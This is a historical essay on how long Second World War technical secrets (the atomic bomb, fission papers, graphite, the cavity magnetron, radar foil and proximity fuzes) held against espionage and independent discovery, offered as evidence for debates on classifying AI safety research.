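# How long wartime technical secrets held against espionage and independent discovery

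## What secrecy can delay, and how secrets are lost

Classification legally restricts information to people a government has cleared to see it. States at war use it to keep weapons and methods from their rivals, and the atomic bomb is the best-known test of how well it works. The United States exploded its first bomb in July 1945, after years of work under heavy secrecy. The Soviet Union exploded its own in August 1949. Secrecy accounts for part of the four years between the two explosions. The Soviet Union would have needed the rest even if the United States had published everything, because it started with little uranium and no reactors.

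How those four years divide matters for a decision governments may face about whether to classify artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. This is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, detecting when they do not, and limiting the harm they can do. A government considering classification would want to know how much time it would gain against a determined rival, and most of the evidence comes from the record of earlier technical secrets.

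A secret's holding time is the period from its creation until a given rival has the same knowledge, by any route. Delay is how much later the rival reaches its goal than it would have if the work had been open. Archives can often settle the holding time, since they show when a document reached Moscow. Measuring delay requires a comparison with what would have happened without secrecy. *Security Classification of Information*, a manual for American classifiers hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a related measure called lead time, whose baseline is the time the information would normally take to travel if nobody classified it. But lead time ends once the rival has the information, so it leaves out the time the rival still needs to build the thing.

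### How the two atomic bombs worked

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron. Each split releases energy and more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of splits multiplies in a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going.

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can be used in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so the two have to be separated by their slight difference in weight, which takes enormous and expensive plants. Using plutonium-239 instead avoids this separation. In a nuclear reactor, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns into neptunium and, after a few days, into plutonium, which chemists can extract with acids. The yield is tiny, and a bomb needs about thirteen pounds, according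 to Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are called fissile materials when they are in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon, in which an explosive charge fired one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. This design does not work with reactor plutonium, because an impurity, plutonium-240, sets off the reaction before the pieces have come together. The Nagasaki bomb and the first Soviet bomb used implosion instead, in which shaped explosives squeezed a plutonium core until it could explode. Squeezing works because the critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

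### The layers of a secret

In 1946 the physicist Louis Ridenour explained to a Senate committee why the word "secret" is misleading when applied to science. Nobody can discover a number that Ridenour has merely thought of, but other scientists can work out the critical mass of uranium-235. Withholding it only tells the other side that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help". FAS's *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, which preserves the testimony, builds a general distinction on it. An invasion date is a subjective secret, which a rival can learn only by stealing it. It fits in a few words and loses its value within weeks, and its owner can change it at the last moment. A technical secret is objective, meaning that any competent group can in principle discover it unaided. It may fill thousands of pages and keep its value for decades.

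Objective secrets come in layers, and the outermost is proof of possibility, the knowledge that something can be done. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" there. The figure is rhetorical, but knowing that an answer exists does help scientists, and it affects governments even more. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a state deciding whether to fund a bomb as facing a bet of unknown size, which it would lose entirely if the bomb proved impossible or too expensive. Hiroshima removed that risk for every other government by showing that a bomb was feasible.

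The next kind of secret is the principle, for instance that squeezing a core can set off the explosion, and it is hard to keep from capable outsiders. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had spent the war on radar and had no part in the bomb project. In the autumn of 1945 they read the pre-war literature and the Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, and held seminars on what they could deduce. Their manuscript of early 1946 described a "spherically symmetrical implosion", an idea the government kept classified until 1951. William Parsons, a naval officer from the bomb project, suspected that the group had tested its guesses in conversation with former Los Alamos physicists. If he was right, the group relied less on deduction than it claimed.

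What they had was still far from a design, which specifies the dimensions, the arrangement of the explosives and the device at the centre that starts the reaction. A design still leaves engineering details to work out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, told Congress in 1945 of "hundreds and hundreds of problems" such as purifying metals and handling dangerous products. Groves thought other nations could solve them too, given money, labour and time. He was more confident about the skill of American workers and managers, which he said no other country would have "in a hurry". Such skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can hardly write down, so it is difficult for a spy to steal on paper. The British, French and Chinese bomb programmes later tested Groves's confidence.

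The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon, concluded from the same ordering that most research should be left open and classification concentrated on detailed drawings and manufacturing technique. It also doubted that anyone had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and gave the feasibility of the atomic bomb as an example.

Fissile material and the plants that make it are physical things, not information, so secrecy cannot withhold them, though export controls or buying up ore may. They also took most of the money. In Ord's breakdown of American spending, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge took 60 per cent and the plutonium works at Hanford 20 per cent, while Los Alamos, where the designers worked, took 4 per cent. Ord warns that such shares understate the difficulty of the intellectual work, because first-rate physicists were scarce at any price.

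### Routes of loss

Espionage is the most familiar way to lose a secret. FAS treats the chance of a leak reaching an adversary as proportional to the number of people who know the secret. For careless talk between colleagues, it treats the chance as closer to the square of that number, because each newcomer can talk to everyone already there. The American bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, though few of them knew what they were making.

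Guarding a secret cannot prevent independent discovery, in which a rival reaches the same result by its own work, without theft or publication. An enemy may also capture a device and take it apart, or watch it in use and infer how it works. For this reason, FAS expects much of the secrecy around a weapon to lapse once troops have it in the field.

Deleting a secret from a text can reveal it. The first printing of the Smyth Report contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of fission products that inhibit a chain reaction. The Americans cut the sentence from the next edition. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that poisoning was a problem to worry about. The Los Alamos reviewers of the Pennsylvania manuscript saw the same risk. They could ask the authors to drop the whole subject of how a bomb comes together, but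 cutting only the passage on implosion would have confirmed it.

Secrets are sometimes published by accident and sometimes as a matter of policy. The US government released the Smyth Report three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, partly to define what former employees could safely discuss. Secrets also spread when people move, because they take with them skills that documents leave out. Wiener recalls that Renaissance Venice had emigrant craftsmen murdered to prevent this.

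Experts have disagreed about how long secrets last. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, thought such pessimism flew "in the face of the facts" and cited the long-kept secret of a method for detecting submarines. Neither offered a count of cases. Both were discussing how long secrets last, which does not establish what a rival lost by waiting.

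### A simple model of delay

A rival needs knowledge and it needs materials, and it can finish only when it has both. Let K be the date it has the knowledge, M the date its materials are ready, and A the time it then takes to assemble and test. It finishes at

F = max(K, M) + A

where max(K, M) is the later of the two dates. K is itself the earliest of three dates: when the rival steals the knowledge, when it works it out, and when somebody publishes it. Captured equipment and recruited staff count as theft here, and inference from hints counts as the rival's own work. Delay bought is F under secrecy minus F under openness.

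An invented rival shows what follows. All figures are years, and dates run from the leader's success.

| Case | Theft | Own work | Publication | K | M | A | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | none | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Secret, spies succeed | 3 | 6 | none | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Secret, spies fail | none | 6 | none | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

If spies succeed, the secret holds for three years but does not delay the rival, which has the design two years before it has the plutonium. Materials are the slowest requirement in this case, so they set the finishing date. If the spies fail, the secret holds for six years and delays the rival by one, because the rival is waiting for knowledge only in the last year. As long as secrecy leaves M and A unchanged, the delay can never exceed the time the secret holds, and it is zero whenever the knowledge arrives before the materials.

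Historians often estimate, Ord reports, that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. This compares the second and third rows of the table, secrecy that leaked and secrecy that did not. It does not measure how much the leaky secrecy still delayed the Soviet bomb relative to openness, which is the difference between the first and second rows. The estimate of one to two years is itself uncertain. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, considers the time saved very hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves.

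The model's worst simplification is treating K and M as independent, because a state has to know which plant to build before it can start building. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the Soviet example. The Western allies controlled the good uranium ore, and the ore left to the Soviets was poorly suited to separating uranium-235 but good enough for breeding plutonium. Plutonium cannot be used in a gun-type bomb, so the stolen implosion design shortened M by making the poorer ore usable for a bomb.

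Suppose the invented rival needs five years to build its plant after it learns which kind to build. Under openness it learns this at once and finishes at 5.5, as before. If secrecy hides the choice of route for two years, M moves to year 7 and F to 7.5, a delay of two years even if a spy delivers the complete bomb design in year 3. On this reckoning, a project's broad outline may help a rival more than its finest details. Critics of the Smyth Report argued much the same in the 1940s against Groves, who guarded the details and released the outline. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who finds the critics "more right than wrong". But the outline is also among the hardest things to keep secret.

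F also leaves out how secrecy slows the side that imposes it. Wiener describes an integral equation that three American war projects, each closed to the others, had to solve independently. The duplication lost them six months to a year, and probably more. If secrecy delays both the leader and a rival by a year, the rival loses no ground.

### What a trained AI model consists of

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. A computer has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an immense quantity of text. Further training rewards useful answers and completed tasks. A frontier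 model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, attributes AI progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better data. It says the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. In the model, chips, data centres and electricity belong to M, while algorithms and the recipe for preparing data belong to K. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that AI research also relies on tacit knowledge, largely research taste, the trained sense of which experiments deserve the effort, and predicts that spies will have trouble passing it on.

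The weights have no counterpart in the bomb project. They can be copied like any other information, but they contain the result of the entire training run. A spy who stole a bomb drawing still needed plutonium, while someone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. A single theft can therefore bypass most of M and A along with K. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer part of the same ability without anyone copying the weights.

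The usual measure of the distance between rival AI developers is capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a measured level of performance and another reaching it. It corresponds to the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. Like that gap, it is imperfect evidence of how much secrecy delayed a rival, because a shortage of chips or a late start also lengthens it.

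## Fission papers disappear from the journals, 1939–1943

Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret before any government did. Their first attempt collapsed in April 1939, and a second succeeded in the United States in the summer of 1940. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian physicist living in New York after fleeing Nazi Germany, was responsible for much of both efforts.

Szilard had worried about the problem for years. In 1933 he conceived of a chain reaction in which one neutron releases two, and in 1934 he patented the idea and had the British government keep the patent secret. The secrecy held back no rival, because Szilard did not know which element would work. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that Szilard was not thinking of fission and wanted to begin his search with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table.

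German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news getting out. It was then too late to keep the idea secret, but nobody yet knew how many neutrons each fission releases, and without that number nobody could tell whether a chain reaction would keep going.

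### The failed pact of 1939

The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the campaign from letters and cables. Szilard went first to Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered his proposal of secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

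On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and saying he might cable later if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris on another matter and mentioned his work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski went ahead, and on 18 March *Nature* published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

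The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French note arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

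Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a sound plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, the editor of the *Physical Review* joined, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan would work. Only the French had yet to agree.

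Joliot-Curie's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on neutrons from fission. Szilard answered that the report concerned a different and harmless effect, neutrons that emerge seconds after the split. Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* attributes the refusal to a single letter that had slipped into the *Physical Review*, but Weart found several other motives. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, which only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia seemed to be promoting. If others published first, the group might lose the credit and the money it needed for work on nuclear power. Its members also thought a bomb would take tons of natural uranium and was many years away, and they doubted that manuscripts passing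 between four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets.

Their second paper, published on 22 April, put the number of neutrons at between three and four per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Nikolaus Riehl, whose company traded in uranium, contacted the army a little later.

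Weart considers the failure disastrous, since the pact had come "within an inch of success". The pact, had it held, might have delayed those letters by some months, because only Paris and Columbia were then doing the experiment. A delay of years is harder to believe, because the discoverers of fission worked in Berlin, and anyone there who thought of a chain reaction would have known which number to measure next.

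### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard tried to keep American fission research out of print, starting with his own. In February 1940 he finished a paper in which he calculated that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably run, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. Madeline Mitchell, the publications manager, confirmed that her office would hold the manuscript until he released it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. The government offered no help, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

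In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner withheld his paper too. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the step before plutonium. They had not connected it with bombs, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

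The protesters were right about the Berkeley letter's importance, but rivals seem to have made little use of it. By Ord's account, German scientists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, and in 1942 they published their own discovery of neptunium. Soviet physicists overlooked the letter for three years and went back to it only in 1943, after spies had told them that plutonium mattered. Turner's idea therefore held for about two months against Germany and nearly three years against the Soviet Union, even though a large clue to it had been published in a journal that both could read.

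The uproar helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had proposed censorship to the National Research Council that spring. Breit wrote to journal editors asking for doubtful papers. He sent these to a few colleagues, including Fermi and Eugene Wigner, and told the editors which to hold. Authors could expect their papers to be published later with the original date. Breit told Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, that he had described his subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and that he trusted his reviewers without official clearance. He left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

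The voluntary arrangement worked. With France falling, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Its task was easier than it might appear because, as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* notes, war work soon absorbed most American physicists and the committee had almost nothing left to review. Wellerstein, in the interview with Grace, credits Szilard's campaign with modest success at the time and a larger effect later, because physicists' review of papers grew by stages into the military secrecy of 1943.

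### What the graphite secret cost Germany

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. The two main candidates were graphite and heavy water. Graphite, a form of carbon, was an ordinary industrial product. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the rare heavy form called deuterium, came almost entirely from one plant in Norway.

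In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the absorption very small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side, and the result stayed secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made their own measurement and concluded that graphite would hardly work as a moderator. The German project turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

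Bothe and Jensen built a sphere of graphite blocks 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the middle, and measured the density of slow neutrons at different distances from it. From this they calculated the diffusion length L, which indicates how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. They expected 61 centimetres and found 36. The absorption follows from

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

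where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and σₛ measures how readily they scatter neutrons. Both σ's are areas: the larger the area, the likelier the event. A shorter diffusion length means stronger absorption.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) collects the wartime figures and recalculates them with modern data.

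| Figure | Absorption, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's theoretical value for pure carbon, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Höcker's upper limit for a working reactor, 1940 | 7.8 |
| Bothe and Jensen, graphite as supplied, 1941 | 9.2 |
| Bothe and Jensen, after subtracting known impurities, 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| American repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value for pure carbon | 3.15 |

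Most of the German excess came from boron, which absorbs neutrons more than two hundred thousand times as strongly as carbon. Bothe's graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million, enough to more than double its absorption. He checked for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but much of the boron had escaped during the burning. Because the ash absorbed little, he blamed the carbon. Fermi ran the same test on an American graphite that month and was equally puzzled to find boron missing. The rest of Bothe's error came from a value for the scattering cross-section, σₛ, that was about a fifth too low, which Fermi also used.

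Park and colleagues reject the idea that this error was decisive. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, suggested that boron might explain Bothe's result. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the boron and accepted that pure carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had found. It ruled out graphite anyway, because it thought a purer product was practically impossible to make. Fermi's measurement would have supported what the army already thought likely, but would not have given it purer graphite.

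The Americans also had trouble getting pure graphite. They succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42 and taking over much of a large manufacturer's capacity under the highest war priority. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was severely short of coke of any kind. But after the war a former manager at Siemens, which had made Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied something purer if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect he meant heating the graphite further, which drives off other minerals but leaves the boron.

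The secret was also less well kept than the story implies. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published an accurate account of graphite's qualities as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and neither the Germans nor the British appear to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have drawn more attention, so this does not refute Weart's argument. But the British, who were allies, also rejected graphite after a faulty measurement and did not learn of their mistake until the Americans told them. American silence about graphite therefore hindered the British at least as clearly as it did the Germans.

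Withholding Fermi's number therefore most likely did not delay a German bomb. By early 1942 the army wanted only projects that would produce results in the foreseeable future, and it handed the uranium work to a civilian ministry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard that Katja Grace did for the institute, is slightly more generous, concluding that his efforts probably slowed Germany in expectation but may not have mattered much, since the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

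Szilard's withheld reactor paper may have been the greater loss to rivals. In July 1939 he had worked out that a reactor runs best with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator. German physicists mostly tried alternating layers and did not test a lattice until February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures, and in 1940 wrongly concluded that any reactor would need uranium enriched in uranium-235. They believed this until spies corrected them in 1943, and then found the lattice almost at once. But they could not have built much with it earlier, because they had only a couple of tonnes of uranium and from June 1941 were fighting a German invasion.

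### What a rival can learn from silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. This spontaneous fission was an important discovery, but no American responded to it. According to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, later recalled that the lack of a reply helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

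By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from recent foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its research and build a bomb. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western projects.

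Flyorov had reasoned correctly, but Soviet intelligence already knew what he was telling the leadership. Moscow had received a summary of the British bomb reports in September 1941, and by early 1942 several sources had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. A spy's copy of a government report was much better evidence than a gap in a journal. The letter may have strengthened the case for a Soviet project, and it probably helped bring a good physicist back to the work, but there is little reason to think the project would have started much later without it.

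V.A. Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, had told the Soviet leadership that a bomb was conceivable before Flyorov did. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) described uranium-235 as a likely explosive of unheard-of power and asked for a special laboratory. Maslov drew mainly on foreign publications and argued from the physics. Leading scientists in Moscow were sceptical, and his appeal failed. By 1942 the leadership had evidence that other governments were taking the idea seriously, which Maslov had not been able to offer.

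German officials made a similar but mistaken inference about chemical weapons in 1943. Germany had secretly developed the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which were far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. That May, Hitler asked whether the Allies had them too, and Otto Ambros, a chemist on the board of IG Farben, told him that they probably did. Historians usually say this was partly because papers on related phosphorus compounds had stopped appearing in American journals. The Allies had no such weapon, and identified tabun only after capturing German shells in 1945. The usual explanation for the missing papers is that American censors were protecting research on insecticides. Fear of retaliation was one of several reasons Germany never used its nerve agents, so the mistake may have helped the Allies.

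Inferring a secret weapons programme from missing papers can succeed in one case and fail in another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, out of 100 situations in which a rival might have a programme, the rival has one in exactly 20 situations. Secrecy makes the relevant papers disappear in 18 of those 20, while papers disappear for innocent reasons in only 8 of the other 80. An observer who finds papers missing is therefore looking at one of 26 situations, 18 of which involve a programme, so the probability of a programme has risen from 20 per cent to 69 per cent.

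Now suppose that war has disrupted publishing so badly that papers disappear in 64 of the 80 innocent cases. Silence then occurs in 82 cases, only 18 of which involve a programme. The probability that silence indicates a programme is 22 per cent, so the observer has learned almost nothing. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how often papers would have disappeared anyway, and an observer who overlooks the disruption will be confident with little reason.

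Fission was closer to the first case. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on it in the year after its discovery, and a subject that busy rarely dies out by itself. The well-known names disappeared from the journals along with the topic. But there were also innocent explanations. TIME, the American news magazine, reported during the war that the *Physical Review* was appearing half as often as before, and remarked in another wartime article that pure research no longer existed in most sciences. So Flyorov's evidence was good but not conclusive. The German case was closer to the second case, since phosphorus compounds had other uses that a country at war might want to hide.

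The American committee's responsibilities covered every field of possible military interest, and the National Academy of Sciences announced the censorship publicly, so readers could infer little from a lack of papers on any one subject. But American scientists could no longer follow one another's work in those fields either.

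## Radar, codebreaking and fuzes in the Second World War, 1939–1945

A fission paper could go unpublished, but most other technical secrets of the war were useful only if the armed forces used them, often where the enemy could recover the equipment. Commanders had to decide whether to use an advantage or hold it in reserve.

### The cavity magnetron

Radar finds an object by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. The width of the beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna one metre across turns 10-centimetre waves into a beam about six degrees wide, but it can hardly aim the 1.5-metre waves that British night fighters used in 1940. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) explains that, with such a wide beam, echoes from the ground hid any aircraft farther away than the fighter's own height. A better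 airborne radar needed about a kilowatt at 10 centimetres, but existing British valves produced only a few watts at that wavelength.

The cavity magnetron is a copper block with a hole through the middle and a ring of smaller cavities opening into it. A heated cathode in the centre gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths. As the electrons sweep past the openings, they make the cavities resonate, much as breath across a bottle makes a note. On 21 February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham got 400 watts from one at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres. The General Electric Company (GEC) turned their laboratory apparatus into a sealed tube that an aircraft could carry, and by September it gave 100 kilowatts. Part of the improvement came from a better cathode that Maurice Ponte, a French engineer, had brought to Britain in May, though nobody told him about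 the cavities.

Engineers in the Soviet Union, Japan and Germany also had the idea of the cavity magnetron. In Leningrad, N.F. Alekseev and D.D. Malairov built a four-cavity version in 1936–37 that gave 300 watts at 9 centimetres, but they never stopped it burning out its cathode at higher power. In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima reached 500 watts at 10 centimetres with eight cavities in April 1939. His work was also a military secret, and when he saw the British magnetron in a London museum in 1953, he could not at first tell it from his own. The German electronics company Telefunken had patents on similar designs from 1935 and 1938. The principle was therefore already known in all three countries, so the secret Britain had to protect was a powerful version that factories could make in quantity.

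Bernard Lovell worked on H2S, a magnetron radar that gave bomber crews a map of the ground below. In 1943 the Telefunken engineer Otto Hachenberg wrote a report on a captured set. Lovell received the report some sixty years later, as he describes in *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*. Hachenberg called the magnetron a copy of a Russian patent. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Randall and Boot knew nothing of the Leningrad work, so Hachenberg was wrong about the copying, but Telefunken clearly knew of that work. When Lovell asked him in the 1970s why Germany had not used the magnetron, Hachenberg said Hitler had ordered them to disregard it and carry on with existing equipment.

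If H2S radar flew over Germany, the Germans would eventually recover a set, and its magnetron, a solid block of copper, was likely to survive the crash. The British considered a version with a different valve, the klystron, whose loss would have mattered less. The contract for that version ended on 15 July 1942, according to the online collection Museo Edelpro, and the magnetron version was then allowed to fly over Europe. Bombers began using it at the end of January 1943. Within days the Germans found a set in the wreck of a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam. The powerful magnetron had stayed secret from Germany for three years, but for nearly all of that time it had not flown over German-held territory.

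*The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the German response through the minutes of the committee in charge, which first met on 22 February. By mid-March Telefunken had apparently copied the magnetron. By 19 May the first four production copies had arrived, and the navy had five Naxos receivers, which warned of nearby centimetre radar. Bauer thinks the navy was still only testing them.

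Producing such equipment in quantity took much longer. German workshops made five to ten magnetrons a week until September 1943, when bombing destroyed the main workshop and left Telefunken to make up to five a month. The committee stopped all unnecessary tests to save the magnetrons it had. Good magnets, detector crystals and test equipment were also scarce. According to the minutes for April 1944, fourteen months after the crash, thirty Naxos sets of the type meant for night fighters were finished but had not yet reached the forces. Trial sets of *Berlin*, a German radar built on the principles of H2S, existed by February 1944, but when it was ready for service that autumn, the air force had little use for it.

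Secrecy probably delayed German centimetre radar, by three years at most. Telefunken already knew the principle but lacked evidence that it was worth pursuing in wartime. The wreck near Rotterdam provided such convincing evidence that Germany took less than three weeks to reverse its decision to stop centimetre work. A British paper in 1940 might have had some of the same effect, but a laboratory result is less persuasive than a working set from an enemy bomber.

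After Rotterdam the Germans were watching for the next Allied advance in radar. In October 1943 a senior physicist told the committee that Germany must never again fall so far behind without its listening service noticing. An aircraft with an American 3-centimetre radar crashed at Meddo in the Netherlands, probably late that year, and by mid-March 1944 Telefunken had almost rebuilt the set. The committee had already found that Naxos could pick up 3-centimetre signals.

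The secrecy also harmed the British. Lovell, in *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, estimates that it kept their equipment out of action for six months, during which submarines sank nearly a million tons of merchant shipping that patrol aircraft with the new radar could have saved. He calls the figure "just calculation". It depends on the Germans being as slow to notice the new wavelength six months earlier as they were in 1943.

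### Foil strips that both sides already had

A metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects the radar's pulses especially well, and aircraft that scatter many such strips fill the radar screen with false echoes. German gun-laying radars worked at a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so strips of 27 centimetres would blind them, but anyone who picked up a strip could copy it.

The British called the strips of radar-jamming foil Window, and the Germans called them Düppel. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Royal Air Force held them back for fear that the Luftwaffe would copy them for its own raids, and the Germans held back for much the same reason. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* adds that neither side was sure the other knew the technique. The Germans were worrying about it by 19 January 1942, when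 a conference of professors met to discuss countermeasures. The date comes from a wartime timetable summarised in the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Düppel considerations*, which also has an entry for August 1941 that may be a typing error.

The RAF first dropped the strips over Hamburg on 24 July 1943. It had gone without a useful weapon for at least eighteen months, partly to hide an idea that the Germans already had, so the secrecy did not delay them.

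Waiting may still have been justified. The British had reason to fear both teaching the Germans the technique and provoking them into using it. News of the January conference would have removed only the first fear. The second became less serious as the German bomber force in the west shrank and the British one grew, because Britain then had more to gain from blinding radars than to lose. German bombers did use the technique over Britain, within a few weeks according to Historic Tech's *WW2 German Anti-Radar Chaff (Düppel) Fragments*. That interval is only rough, since the same page places the Hamburg raid in the autumn.

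### The proximity fuze

Gunners had to set each ordinary anti-aircraft shell to explode after a fixed time, and they usually misjudged the time. A proximity fuze has a tiny radio transmitter in the nose of the shell and sets off the charge when the reflection from the target becomes strong enough. American researchers successfully tested a version for bombs on 6 May 1941, according to Fandom's *Proximity fuze*. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *January 1943* dates its first combat use to 5 January 1943, when the cruiser USS Helena fired shells with the new fuze in the Pacific.

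A proximity fuze destroyed itself when it worked, and to an enemy pilot the result looked like unusually good shooting. But a dud that landed intact could reveal the design, so Allied commanders at first allowed the fuze only over the sea, where duds sank. In 1944 they also allowed its use by guns in England against V-1 flying bombs, because any duds would fall where the Germans could not search.

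Armies on the Continent had to wait for General Eisenhower's permission to fire the new shells, and he had not yet given it when the Germans attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December 1944. According to Allen, Colonel George Axelson, who commanded an American artillery group near Monschau, decided that the emergency mattered more and ordered his gunners to fire them. That month German troops also overran a dump containing thousands of the shells. According to *Shells hunt targets by radio*, a popular magazine article from the time, they did not know what they had captured, and an American counterattack recovered the dump intact. The article celebrates the weapon, but its account is believable because a soldier in a hurry would have had no way to notice that these shells were different.

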